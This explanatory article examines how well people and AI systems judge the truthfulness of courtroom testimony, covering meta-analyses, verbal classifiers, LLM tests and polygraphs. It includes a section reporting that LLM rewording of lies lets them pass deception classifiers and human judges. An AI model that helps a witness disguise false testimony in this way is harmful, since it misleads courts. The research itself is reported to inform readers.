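# AI and the judging of testimony: lie detection, conflicting evidence, context, and the role of human judges and juries

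## How courts judge testimony, and how well people do it

Testimony is what a witness states to a court as evidence, in person or in writing. Courts depend on it because the events they rule on are over. The people who were there often disagree about what happened, so a judge sitting alone or a jury has to decide whom to believe. Lawyers call the judge or jury in this role the fact-finder.

Since the 2000s, researchers have been building AI systems to do parts of this work. Some are classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort statements into truthful and deceptive. Others are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can read a case file and answer questions about it in ordinary language. Whether these systems could help a court depends partly on how well judges and juries do without them. Psychologists have studied that for decades,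 with mostly discouraging results.

### A dispute about a traffic light

An invented case shows what judging testimony involves. At dusk, a car hits a man on a pedestrian crossing, and he sues the driver. She testifies that her light was green, and he testifies that he had the walk signal. A woman who was at a bus stop across the road testifies that the car ran a red light. The city's log records when the signals changed, but nobody can place the collision to within half a minute. The driver's phone contains a message she sent her manager a few minutes before the collision, which reads "running late, there in five."

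The fact-finder has to judge whether each of these people is being honest and, separately, whether each is accurate. The woman at the bus stop has no obvious reason to lie, but she may have looked up only when she heard the impact, and seen a light that had changed a second before. The fact-finder also has to compare the accounts with the other evidence, here the signal log, which would favor one side if the time of the collision were known more precisely. The message bears on why the driver acted as she did, since someone who is late has a reason to speed through a changing light, though many late drivers stop. A person or a machine could be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so a single accuracy figure for "AI in court" would mean very little.

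A court must decide even when the evidence leaves the answer open. The pedestrian brought the claim, so he carries the burden of proof and loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how sure the fact-finder must be. In a civil claim like this one, it is normally "more likely than not". If the judge finds the two stories equally likely, the driver wins, and the judge need not find that the pedestrian lied. If the driver were charged with a crime, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the light was red, so the driver could lose the civil case and still be acquitted of the crime on the same three witnesses' testimony.

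Before any of that, each side can cross-examine the other side's witnesses. The driver's lawyer would ask the woman at the bus stop which way she was facing, whether she wears glasses, and why she told the police she "heard a bang and turned round".

The law has many rules about which evidence a court may hear, but much less guidance on how far to believe it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* points out, judges and juries must rely on principles from outside the law. American jurors do get some guidance about demeanor, which is a witness's manner while testifying, such as expression, tone, gaze and hesitation. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) quotes model instructions for one group of federal courts that direct jurors to a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying".

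Appeal courts also rely on demeanor. Appeal judges usually work from the transcript, and they rarely overturn a finding that rests on whom the trial judge believed. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court explained that only the trial judge can notice the changes in demeanor and tone of voice that affect whether a listener believes a witness. The Court left an exception for a story that documents contradict, or that is too implausible on its face for a reasonable fact-finder to accept. It also gave other reasons for deference, such as the waste of deciding the same facts twice. Psychologists can test the claim about demeanor by measuring whether watching a witness helps people tell truth from lies.

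### Honest, objective, and able to see

A witness's credibility, or how far she deserves belief, has more than one component. In *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, Schum (2005) separated these components by asking what would have to be true for a witness to know what she reports. David Schum trained in psychology and mathematics and spent his career studying how people reason from evidence.

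Suppose the woman at the bus stop testifies that the light was red. The court has only her statement, and has to reason back from it to the light in three steps. The first, which Schum calls veracity, is whether she believes what she said. If she does, the second step, objectivity, is whether she based that belief on what her senses told her or on what she expected or wanted to see. A witness who already thinks the drivers on that road are reckless may fail this step while being honest. If she relied on her senses, the third step, observational sensitivity, is how good they were at dusk, from across the road, with a bus pulling in.

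The scheme comes from a definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which goes back to Plato. Philosophers have been producing counterexamples to it for decades. Schum found them imaginative but hardly convincing, and used the definition anyway to see where it would lead. He arrived at much the same questions that lawyers had learned over centuries to ask witnesses.

He also drew on signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from electrical engineering to study how faint a light or sound people can detect. Experimenters present a signal on some trials and only background noise on others, then record how often the subject reports a signal in each case. A court needs both rates for a witness. Suppose the woman at the bus stop would say "red" nine times in ten when the light is red and six times in ten when it is green. Her report is then weak evidence that the light was red,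 because the ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is only 1.5.

Schum distinguished a witness's credibility from their competence, meaning their access to the event and ability to understand it. The woman at the bus stop had access, for example, but that doesn't make her credible. Schum had seen intelligence reports in which a source's good access was given as a reason to believe the source, and he thought this could lead to errors.

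*Tests of testimonial credibility (Schum)*, a 1998 University of Texas lecture slide, lists some twenty things to check, including defects of the senses, the length of the observation, expectations, memory, outside influence, interest in the outcome, earlier inconsistent statements and conflict with other evidence. Demeanor is also on the list, but a fact-finder could check most of the other items without looking at the witness.

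Even a perfect lie detector would therefore test only veracity. If the driver sincerely remembers a green light that was red, the detector would pass her, and the court would still not know the color of the light. Lawyers sometimes play down this kind of honest error. The Law Society of Scotland's *summary trials deciding the facts* accepts that observation and memory are imperfect, but argues that mistakes usually affect minor details and not the essential facts. That may well be true of whether there was a collision at all, but it is less reassuring when a whole case depends on one detail that lasted a few seconds.

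### Fifty-four percent

Judging honesty is the part of assessing testimony with the best-known human score. Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents, dated from 1941 to 2005, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, about 41 people each watched 16 strangers speak for just under a minute apiece and called each statement a lie or the truth. They had no special training or equipment and could not check anything. In most of the studies, half the statements were lies, so guessing would score 50%.

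On average, people judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Psychologists call this truth bias, a tendency to believe statements whether or not they are true. Average scores for particular groups ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extremes came from small samples, and larger studies gave results closer to the average. About 44% of the statements people called lies were true.

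Bond and DePaulo point out that, by the usual statistical measure, this effect is larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. The ability is real but far too weak to be much use in judging one witness.

They went on to compare conditions that one might expect to matter.

| Condition | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 50.5% |
| Sound without picture | 53.0% |
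| Picture and sound | 54.0% |
| Speaker with no special motive to succeed | 53.4% |
| Speaker with a special motive to succeed | 53.9% |
| Speaker with no time to prepare | 53.2% |
| Speaker with time to prepare | 53.7% |
| Lay people judging | 53.3% |
| Professionals judging | 54.5% |

These averages come from different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain some of the small gaps. That seems to be true of the professionals' advantage, which disappears when Bond and DePaulo adjust for the other conditions. The 2,842 professionals included police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 19 studies where professionals and lay people judged the same statements, the lay people did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Across the whole literature, professionals were more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for everyone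 else.

Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar*, reached the same result from 108 studies with 16,537 subjects. They also found no significant relation between accuracy and a person's age, experience, education or confidence. The finding about confidence is awkward for a legal system in which a trial judge's confident judgment of a witness is so hard to appeal. There also doesn't seem to be a gifted minority whom courts could recruit. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis of individual scores, also by Bond and DePaulo, in which the best people reached about 75%, but guessing alone would have produced a top score that high.

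### What seeing the witness adds

The doctrine that appeal courts should defer to trial judges on testimony assumes that seeing a witness helps in judging whether the witness is truthful. In controlled experiments, people distinguished lies from truths better with a written transcript than with silent video. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference between transcript, sound alone, and picture with sound. This does not prove that there is no difference, but if seeing a witness helped as much as the doctrine assumes, people with the full recording should have done better than people with the transcript.

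One reason is that behavior gives few signs of lying. Researchers have examined 158 possible behavioral cues. Most had no link with lying, and the rest were generally only weakly linked. Even these weak links may be overstated. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, describe a simulation in which a slight preference for publishing positive results was enough to produce a research record like the real one, even if no cue, verbal or behavioral, helped people to spot a lie. Researchers who still hope to find reliable nonverbal signs agree that nobody has found one in more than fifty years and several hundred studies.

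People nonetheless hold a firm stereotype, found all over the world, that liars fidget and avoid eye contact. Anxious people do this too. In silent video, viewers judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had nothing at stake, but only 47% when the speakers had a reason to want to be believed. Bond and DePaulo conclude that people who badly want others to believe them look deceptive whether or not they are lying. A pedestrian whose compensation depends on the judge's opinion of him has a strong reason to want to be believed.

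In an experiment relevant to video hearings, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026, *Through the Looking-Glass*) showed 2,000 people short clips of speakers telling true or invented stories about someone they knew. Some clips were unaltered. In others, software had smoothed the speaker's skin and replaced the background, or had replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. Accuracy did not change, although the experiment could have missed a shift of a percentage point or two. Viewers believed about 60% of the statements in every version, although half were lies. The alterations did reduce viewers' trust in the speaker and confidence in their own judgment, most of all when avatars and real faces appeared in the same session.

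### Why lies come out later

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, proposed truth-default theory to explain why people detect lies poorly but still manage well enough. It holds that people ordinarily take what they hear as true without considering the alternative, and that this habit serves them well because most of what they hear is true. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent reported none, and 5% of respondents accounted for almost half of all the lies. People may misreport their own lying, but if the pattern is roughly right, a person who believes everybody will seldom be wrong. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, give a hidden goal, an inconsistency, and a warning from a third party as examples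 of what triggers suspicion.

On this theory a lie looks and sounds much like the truth while the liar is telling it. It differs in how it stands to the rest of the world, and that shows up later, when a receipt or another witness contradicts it or the liar confesses. This is why Levine expects evidence and confession to catch most of the lies that anyone catches. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study, with Levine among its authors, that asked people to describe how they had discovered a lie. They rarely mentioned anything in the liar's behavior at the time. They had found out from physical evidence or from other people, and it had taken days, weeks or months. (Nobody can report on a lie they never discovered, so the study says nothing about how many those were.)

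In a trial, unlike in daily life, an opposing lawyer is there to raise suspicion. But suspicion alone does not make people better at telling lies from truths. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, groups that caught more of the lies also tended to disbelieve more of the truths, because they were more skeptical of all statements.

### Lies that courts have caught

Research on actual perjury is sparse. Krukovsky and Mosechkin (2024), in *Perjury*, read 230 Russian court verdicts from 2014 to 2021 on knowingly false testimony, expert opinions and translations. About a third of the verdicts gave the motive as helping the defendant, and the courts often did not ask why the witness wanted to help. Friendship accounted for another 19%, money for 12% and family ties for 10%. No verdict recorded fear of retaliation as a motive, which surprised Krukovsky and Mosechkin, who suspect a quirk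 of their sample. In 42 episodes, or 18%, there were indirect signs that people had agreed on a false story. False accounts that support one another are harder to expose, which matters for any fact-finder who relies on agreement between witnesses. If the driver in the invented case had a friend in the passenger seat, the friend's word that the light was green would deserve some caution.

*LegalEye* (2025), which presents an AI system for detecting lies in court, cites this study as showing that courts rarely identify perjury. The study cannot show this because its sample includes only cases in which somebody suspected perjury and a court ruled on it, which leaves out the lies that nobody noticed.

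Estimates of how common perjury is vary widely. A Russian paper cites a figure of 8.8% of trials from *And Nothing but the Truth* (Crank and Curtis, 2023), which stresses how little research there is. An online survey in the thesis *Perjury: Establishing a Better Understanding of the Forgotten Crime* put it at 29.9% of interactions with legal personnel, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither helps a judge much in deciding whether a particular witness is lying.

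### What a trial has that a laboratory lacks

Lawyers reasonably object that the 54% figure may not apply in court. A student who lies about a friend in a psychology experiment risks nothing, while a lying witness risks prosecution, faces hostile questions and has to reconcile the story with documents. The fact-finder may also have days to consider the testimony.

The evidence on stakes gives this reply little support. In 20 studies that varied the speaker's motivation directly, lies by motivated speakers were somewhat easier to tell from truths, but the gain does not appear across the wider literature. Researchers have even studied murderers' lies, and Bond and DePaulo report that detection of high-stakes lies also stays within a few points of 50%. Other features of a trial could make lies easier or harder to detect. Experiments that varied preparation found planned lies harder to detect,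 and a witness usually has months to plan. Having seen a speaker before raised accuracy from 52% to 56%, so hearing a witness testify at length may help. People who talked with the speaker did no better than people who only watched.

The reply is stronger on documents and time, and Bond and DePaulo largely concede it. In the experiments they pooled, people had to decide on the spot, without knowing what the speaker stood to gain and with nothing to check the story against. Outside the laboratory, people say they catch lies by using the time, knowledge of motives and evidence that these participants lacked.

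Brennen and Magnussen think the best method now available is built on them. The interviewer first asks for a free account without revealing what the authorities already know, then introduces that evidence late and gradually. In the traffic case, the driver would describe her whole journey before anyone mentioned the phone. If she says she was in no hurry, the message to her manager contradicts her, and no one has to read her face. The contradiction still needs interpreting, because honest people misremember too. The method is also meant for police interviews, whereas the parties to a civil case normally exchange documents before trial, so the driver would probably come to court knowing about the message and with an explanation ready. It is hard to say how much of the method's benefit would remain.

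Structured ways of analyzing a statement detect lies better than intuition does, though not by enough to be reliable. Loconte and colleagues put human accuracy with such tools at around 70%. The most widely used is Criterion-Based Content Analysis, which courts in many countries admit. An assessor looks for features thought typical of real memories, such as unexpected complications or an admission of having forgotten something. Brennen and Magnussen calculate the error rates implied by a favorable estimate of its power. An assessor who set the threshold to catch 95% of lies would also label 75% of true statements as lies. If the threshold were set to mislabel only 1% of true statements, the assessor would catch fewer than 9% of lies. They also describe the experiment with the most hopeful result in this literature, in which eight hours of training raised the accuracy of a group of experienced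 US police officers from barely above chance to around 90%. But much of the evidence for the method comes from a single laboratory, and the officers judged recorded statements rather than live witnesses.

None of these experiments tests cross-examination itself, which has repeatedly failed to stop at least one kind of witness, the informant. Krukovsky and Mosechkin cite figures from the Innocence Project, an American organization that works to free wrongly convicted people. The figures show that informants' testimony contributed to more than 15% of the wrongful convictions that DNA evidence later overturned, sometimes decades after the trial. Informants often testify in the hope of a lighter sentence or some other reward, a motive that a defense lawyer can easily explain to the jury. The 15% figure covers only wrongful convictions, so it cannot show how often cross-examination works.

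## Judging truthfulness from a witness's words

People judge honesty about as well from a transcript as from a full recording, so a machine that analyzes only words loses little by lacking audio and video. Courts also have plenty of text for it to analyze, including transcripts, police interviews and written statements. Researchers have either trained classifiers on such text or asked a general-purpose LLM whether a statement is a lie. Trained classifiers have usually outperformed unaided people on text similar to their training data. LLMs asked this question have done about as well as people, which is barely better than guessing.

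### From transcript to probability

Anyone building a classifier to assess the driver's statement about the traffic light would first need a large set of labeled statements. One such set, Hippocorpus, contains about 5,000 short stories. Some writers described something that had happened to them in the previous six months. Others received a two- or three-sentence summary of such an event and made up a story about it.

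*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) describes three further steps. The first is to turn each text into numbers. A program may count the words in certain categories, such as words for seeing or thinking, or count the names, dates and places, or count how often each word appears. Newer programs use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

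Next comes training, in which an algorithm works out how much each number should count. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the program adds everything up into a score, z, and converts the score into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the text, each w is the weight for that feature, and b is a constant. Training adjusts b and the weights so that, as far as the features allow, the program gives high probabilities to the statements labeled deceptive and low ones to the others.

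Suppose, using invented numbers, that training has set b to 0.4. Each name, place or clock time per hundred words has a weight of −0.3, and each word like "think" or "guess" per hundred words has a weight of +0.5. If the driver's statement has four names, places or times and two words like "think" per hundred words, then z = 0.4 − 1.2 + 1.0 = 0.2, and the probability of deception is about 0.55.

Someone still has to choose a threshold. The program labels the driver's statement deceptive at a threshold of 0.5 and truthful at 0.8. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but increases the number of missed lies. The last step is to test the program on labeled statements that were not in its training data.

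Many recent systems take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on the labeled statements. With this method, called fine-tuning, the builders do not have to choose the features themselves. But it is hard to tell which features produced a result, and this makes the result harder for a witness to contest.

An LLM has had no such preparation when a user just pastes in a statement and asks whether it is truthful. The model has learned from a lot of writing about lying, some of it research and some of it folklore, but nobody has shown it which statements of this kind turned out to be false or set its threshold for judging one false. Some researchers partly address this by including a few labeled examples in the prompt.

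### What an invented story lacks

Truthfulness can be judged from a witness's words only if the words of true and false statements differ. Psychologists have several theories about how they differ, most of which start from the idea that people describe real experiences somewhat differently from imagined ones. According to reality monitoring theory, experience leaves sensory traces in memory, so a true account should contain more sights, sounds, places and times, and an invented one should contain more signs of thinking.

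A related approach is to look for details and complications. An honest driver might mention that she missed her usual turning because of roadworks and had to double back. A liar has no reason to invent the roadworks, and each invented detail is one more thing to remember.

The verifiability approach is based on the idea that liars want their stories to sound detailed but do not want anyone to check them. They are therefore likely to offer details that nobody can follow up ("I was listening to the radio") and avoid those that a named person, a camera or a card payment could confirm. The method counts details that someone could check, whether or not anyone does. That is sensible in an experiment, because the researchers usually have no means of checking. A court often does, and it would learn more by getting the card records than by counting how many times a witness mentioned a shop.

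Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) compare the results of these approaches in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. Most of the figures come from earlier reviews, and some were converted from other statistics.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Computer count of a single type of word | 55.2% |
| Verifiable details alone | 59.7% |
| Several cues, combined as well as theory allows | 67.9% |
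| Trained people scoring a statement against a checklist | 70% |
| Interviews designed to make lying harder work | 71% |
| Automated classifiers, average | 74.4% |

Each cue is weak alone, and the gains come from combining them, though detail may be an exception. Kleinberg and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 in which lay people rated only how detailed a statement was. Their ratings separated truths from lies with 65–70% accuracy, while people who judged honesty directly were 50–52% accurate. A year earlier, Brennen and Magnussen had reported agreement among researchers that nobody had demonstrated a simple verbal cue that people can detect, but detail would be one if the newer result holds up.

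The amount of detail would be a hard cue to use on a witness, though, because it depends on what the lawyers ask, how long ago the event was, and how well the witness speaks the language of the court. The dispute about the traffic light concerns a second or two at a crossing, and an honest witness may have very little to say about it.

### What trained classifiers have achieved

The 74.4% in the table is the average for 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets, which Loconte and colleagues gathered from 25 years of research. It is calculated as if half the statements were true and half false, so guessing would score 50%. The margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points, but individual results vary widely.

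*Detecting Deception through Linguistic Cues* (Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues, 2025) compared people and classifiers on the same 62 interview transcripts. Lay people judged them with 54.7% accuracy, and experts trained in reality monitoring reached 59.4%. Classifiers reached 69.4% with features from psychological theory and 77.3% with features that a program extracted automatically. The sample was small, so the gap between those two scores is about five transcripts. Classifiers that used only the reality monitoring criteria did not do significantly better than the human judges.

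Better technology has barely raised the average. Loconte and colleagues found that embeddings added only 1.5 percentage points over word counts and similar features. Fine-tuned language models of the type introduced in 2018 scored 3.5 points higher than older statistical methods, while LLMs scored slightly lower. The LLM figure comes from only 12 reports, mostly of models that researchers had simply asked for a judgment. The search for reports ended in March 2025, so the result has little bearing on the models of late 2026.

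Loconte and colleagues argue that accuracy in detecting lies from words has hit a ceiling. Checklists, special interviews and machine learning have little in common, yet all average between 70% and 75%. One explanation is that the words of liars and honest people overlap too much for any reader to do much better. Another, which Loconte and colleagues lean toward, is that researchers keep using the same flawed data. They say only that current research practices are unlikely to raise accuracy. An average is also a poor guide to what the best system could do, and some classifiers have scored far above 75%.

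But those high scores deserve suspicion. About a quarter of the reports used sets of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from paid workers on a crowdsourcing site. A classifier can do well on these by learning to tell tourists' writing from crowdworkers' writing, without learning anything about lying. Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, report a score of 92.5 out of 100 on hotel reviews and perfect scores with three models on a set of 236 book reviews. They attribute the perfect scores to quirks of the dataset.

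Fake reviews make up about 42% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues examined. Accounts of past experiences, which are much closer to testimony, make up 16%. Eighty-two percent of the reports used only English.

### How researchers know who lied

A classifier learns from labels, so their accuracy limits its own. Researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each statement was true. This is easy to get if a participant describes an object that the researcher can see, or commits a mock theft under instructions. Only about 12% of the reports used data of this quality.

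In another 38%, the researchers told some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, for instance about a holiday, but could not check whether they complied. Classifiers tested on such data scored 5.7 percentage points higher than those tested on data that researchers could verify. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the instruction may make the two groups differ more clearly than real lying would.

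In about a quarter of the reports, the researchers inferred who had lied. Some relied on the opinions of human raters. Since people detect lies barely better than chance, a classifier trained on those opinions mostly learns what people find suspicious. Others took the outcome of a trial as proof of who had told the truth. A classifier trained on verdicts learns whom courts tend to believe, so a judge who used it would be relying partly on earlier verdicts.

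Samaradiwakara and colleagues tested language models on two sets of courtroom statements. One has 2,147 short utterances from 35 Italian criminal hearings. The other has 121 statements from American trials, with labels that depend on how the trials ended. They scored each model with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed lies and false accusations. On the Italian set, the best fine-tuned model scored 72. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 41 without examples and 66 with four labeled examples.

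On the American set, four examples raised GPT-4o's score from 42 to 85, but the test portion was only a tenth of the set, or about a dozen statements. When Samaradiwakara and colleagues repeated the test on ten different portions, GPT-4o averaged 54 without examples and 78 with them. One of the fine-tuned models fell from 78 to 61 when retested this way.

A score of 78 is still high, and another test produced a similar result. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah and colleagues, 2025) also tested GPT-4o on the American set, and Markowitz and Levine, two communication researchers, report that the model reached nearly 80% accuracy there, though it did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and on opinions about friends. The examples may explain part of the success, because Samaradiwakara and colleagues' program picked them partly for their similarity to the statement being judged. Some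 may therefore have come from the same trial, which would reveal a lot about the label. A real court would have no labeled statements from the trial it was hearing.

Better labels are hard to get because lies told in real life usually can't be verified. Most of the lies that researchers can verify are ones they asked people to tell.

### New topics and partly true stories

Researchers also test most classifiers on statements from the same source as the training statements. A court could not count on having training statements that match the testimony. For example, no one has a collection of verified lies by drivers about traffic lights, so a classifier for that testimony would have to be trained on other kinds of statements. Researchers can simulate this with a cross-dataset test, which uses statements from a source or setting that is new to the system.

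In the doctoral thesis *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, Loconte (2026) fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a Google language model, to detect lies about people's opinions, memories and plans. The model reached up to 79.3% accuracy on test statements from datasets it had trained on, but fell to chance level on a new dataset. Loconte concludes that there is no universal rule for spotting deception, and that a model needs to have seen examples of the relevant kind.

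The meta-analysis found a much smaller drop, averaging 4.7 percentage points, when classifiers moved to a different dataset. That average may include many moves between similar datasets, such as from one set of reviews to another, whereas opinions and memories differ more. Researchers tested only 24% of the classifiers in the wider review on a different dataset. Nobody knows how much court testimony differs from existing training sets, and measuring the difference would require verified lies from court.

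Another difficulty is that liars rarely invent everything. The driver could describe her route, the weather, the dusk and the collision honestly, and lie only about the color of the traffic light. Researchers call a false detail in an otherwise true account an embedded lie. Because most of such a statement is true, it has all the sensory detail and checkable facts that researchers expect in an honest one. Research suggests that most real-life lies take subtle forms like this. Yet only five of the 248 papers in Loconte's review studied embedded lies specifically, while 148 studied outright fabrication.

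To fill the gap, Loconte collected 2,088 truthful and deceptive statements, with the embedded lies marked. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, identified the deceptive ones with 64% accuracy at best. That is better than people usually manage but well below the 74% average for classifiers in general. It is probably also closer to what a court could expect.

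A single verdict on a whole statement can also mislead when the statement contains embedded lies. Suppose the driver lies about where she was going, because she had told her manager something else, but tells the truth about the light. A classifier that labels her statement deceptive would be correct but would mislead the court about the light, the only fact that matters.

### Asking a language model

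LLMs can judge a statement without first being trained on statements labeled true or false, and anyone can give an LLM a witness statement to judge. In early tests, they mostly rated statements as true. A 2024 study found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were about as accurate as people, and called almost every statement true even when the question encouraged suspicion.

A later model showed the opposite tendency in some settings. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. They gave it video or audio recordings, not transcripts, and told it to take on various personas. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends. According to the preprint, it judged 71.7% of those descriptions truthful, a stronger truth bias than people usually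 show.

The same model, Gemini, became harsher when it judged interviews in which students denied cheating at a trivia game, calling more than three-quarters of them liars. The researchers knew which students were lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Michigan State University, reports that in one of the studies the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that averages to about 53%, and most of the model's apparent skill at catching liars comes from disbelieving nearly everyone. When the share of liars was closer to real life, accuracy fell to 15.9%.

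This is lie bias, the opposite of truth bias. It would be dangerous in a criminal court, where an accusation is usually followed by a denial, because denials triggered the bias in this model.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (August 2026), Markowitz and Levine tested whether LLMs would do better if they knew the research, using seven theories of deception. They took 700 statements from five published datasets, including hotel reviews, the cheating interviews and the American trials, this time as text. Four models judged every statement: GPT-4o, Llama 3, and two from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In half of the runs, the model received six relevant passages from the theory's main publications, and in the other half only an outline of the theory. The models made 39,200 judgments in total.

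Accuracy was nearly the same with the passages (54.5%) as without them (54.6%), and almost exactly the human average. It varied slightly with the choice of theory, from 50.9% to 58.8%. The theory of details and complications did best, as one might expect with text, since several of the other theories are partly about faces and nerves.

The theories had a much larger effect on how often the models called statements truthful. Models that followed the verifiability approach called only 32% of the statements truthful, presumably because few short statements contain much that anyone could check. Models that followed Levine's own truth-default theory, which holds that most people are honest, called 88% truthful. (Levine took no part in setting up the models or analyzing the results.) Markowitz and Levine interpret this to mean that a theory gave the models no new information about a statement,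 only a rule for deciding when they had no information to go on.

For a court, the effect of the theory included in the question matters more than the accuracy figure. On the cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. A lawyer who wanted an LLM to find a witness dishonest could get that result more often by choosing which theory to include, and could cite respectable research for the choice.

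Claude Sonnet 4.6 was significantly more accurate than the other three models, and also the most inclined to believe the statements. This is some sign that newer models do better, but DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is also recent, did poorly. Stronger models were available by December 2026, and these scores do not show the limit of what those models can do. Still, there is reason to doubt that a more capable model would do much better on this task, because the statements were short and the models had no evidence to compare them with. No model can tell whether a reviewer stayed at a hotel if nothing in the review indicates it.

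### Statements that an AI has reworded

Everything so far assumes that the words belong to the witness, an assumption that LLMs have weakened. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether rewording could get lies past a classifier that was normally 78% accurate and had previously caught those lies with high confidence. After Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, reworded them to sound true, 90.6% passed as truthful, compared with 52.7% when people reworded them.

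Even when Pfründer and colleagues asked the model only for a plain paraphrase, without mentioning lying, 35.4% of the lies passed. Some of this is regression to the mean, because a score picked for being extreme tends to be less extreme the second time, but those lies still passed. The researchers suspect that retelling, translating or summarizing a statement could have the same effect.

A plain paraphrase made fewer than 1% of true statements look deceptive, and the LLM mostly failed to make them look like lies even when told to. Whatever the instruction, its rewording tended to add the sort of detail that theory associates with truth. An honest witness who asks an LLM to tidy up her English therefore seems to run little risk of looking like a liar. But a lying witness may erase the signs that a classifier uses to detect lies, even if she only wants better English, and she probably will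 if she is trying to erase them.

The result comes from one classifier, and another might do better. An earlier experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests the problem is more general. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, rewrote invented stories, and a classifier's accuracy fell to 51% when the rewriting was tailored to that classifier. When the rewriting was tailored to human readers, their accuracy also fell to chance, including that of readers who rated only the level of detail. Rewriting tailored to one kind of judge worked much less well on the other.

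Lawyers have long drafted and polished written statements for their witnesses, so courts have never been able to assume that every phrase is the witness's own. Now a witness can use AI to do the same in seconds, without anyone else knowing. If a classifier rates such a statement as truthful, the court learns very little. Live answers to unexpected questions are less affected, although a witness can also rehearse from a reworded text.

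### Honest mistakes

All these systems test only what Schum called veracity. A classifier has no category for an honest witness who is mistaken, because its training statements came from people who were either telling the truth as they knew it or making something up. Loconte and colleagues mention honest mistakes as another flaw in the labels, because a statement labeled true may contain falsehoods its author never noticed.

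A tool for detecting honest mistakes would need different labels, showing whether each witness was right. Experimenters can get these by staging an event, since they then know what happened. By 2024, researchers had taken a step in this direction by applying AI to eyewitnesses' statements about how confident they were that they had identified the right person. Identifications suit this approach because each has one correct answer, and a witness can say in a sentence or two how sure she is and why.

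A question about the color of a traffic light also has one correct answer, but a tool trained on line-up identifications would have to judge a new kind of material, which FLAN-T5 failed to do. It would also have only the wording to go on. A fact-finder has to connect the words of the woman at the bus stop, who "heard a bang and turned round", with where she was standing and the timing of the signals to see why they matter.

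## Judging truthfulness from face, voice and body

A video of the driver's testimony shows much that a transcript leaves out, such as where she looks, how long she pauses, and whether her voice changes when the lawyer asks about the light. Systems that analyze these things depend on the idea that lying has physical effects. It may frighten people or take mental effort, and either could show in the face, voice or body. But a courtroom frightens honest witnesses too, and remembering a collision from two years ago also takes effort. People find few useful signs of lying in a speaker's behavior, but the builders of these systems hope a machine can detect signs too faint or complicated for people to notice.

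### The polygraph

John Larson, a California police officer with a doctorate in physiology, built an early polygraph soon after the First World War. It recorded blood pressure, pulse and breathing, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020). A later version added a sensor for sweat, which makes skin conduct electricity better. The examiner first asks questions to find the person's normal levels, then asks about the crime and looks for sudden changes.

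A polygraph measures arousal, and the examiner has to infer from it whether the person is lying. Innocent people get nervous too, and a practiced liar can distort the readings by biting their tongue or stepping on a tack. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in a 2003 report that the polygraph detects liars at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Its accuracy in real investigations is harder to establish, because guilty people who pass seldom confess afterwards, and some innocent people who fail confess falsely.

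Most American courts exclude polygraph results unless both sides consent, but juries sometimes hear them. In 2006, police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus of a robbery at knifepoint, and he offered to take a polygraph test to clear himself. His mother died a few days before the test, and he was distraught when he took it and failed. The officer who ran the test told the jury that the device was a reliable "truth indicator", and the jury convicted him. Mervilus had served more than three years when an appeals court threw out the conviction. At his second trial, in 2013, the jury acquitted him after 40 minutes.

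### From a video to a score

In the early 2000s, researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University built Silent Talker, a lie detector that uses a camera instead of a polygraph's straps and sensors. It tracks about 40 features, such as blink speed and head angle. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, looks for combinations of these features that the liars in its training videos had in common. In early tests, which used a staged theft, its accuracy never exceeded 80%. Janet Rothwell, who trained it, told MIT Technology Review that it failed completely when a participant wore glasses.

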